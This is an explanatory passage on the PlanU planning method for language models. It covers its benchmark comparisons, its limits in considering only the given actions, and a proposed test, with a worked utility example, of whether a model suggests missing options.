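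Deng and colleagues tested PlanU on five benchmarks, including stacking blocks, planning trips and online shopping. They compared it with methods including Tree of Thoughts, which searches through several lines of reasoning, and Reflexion, which has the model learn from its own mistakes. Several existing methods did much worse at stacking blocks when each action had a 20% chance of failing than when actions always worked. Deng and colleagues report that PlanU outperforms leading methods in several environments.

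These tests involve choosing among given options, and at each point PlanU considers only the actions already available there. Its bonus for unfamiliar situations may lead it to discover new results of those actions, but the bonus won't add a lift to the delivery robot's choices. PlanU also learns what its actions do by trying them in the environment during the search. That is harmless in a simulation, but a real robot can't safely learn this way that it might fall onto somebody.

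Researchers could test whether a model notices missing options by removing the best option from a problem whose solution they know and counting how often the model suggests it. Suppose the removed option is using the lift, which has a utility of 90, the best listed plan has a utility of 83, and the model suggests the lift in 30% of runs. If the robot uses the lift whenever the model suggests it, the suggestions add 2.1 points on average. The researchers would also have to subtract the losses from bad suggestions, such as sending the robot to a lift that doesn't exist. They could remove only options they had thought of themselves, so a model could pass the test and still miss options that nobody has considered.
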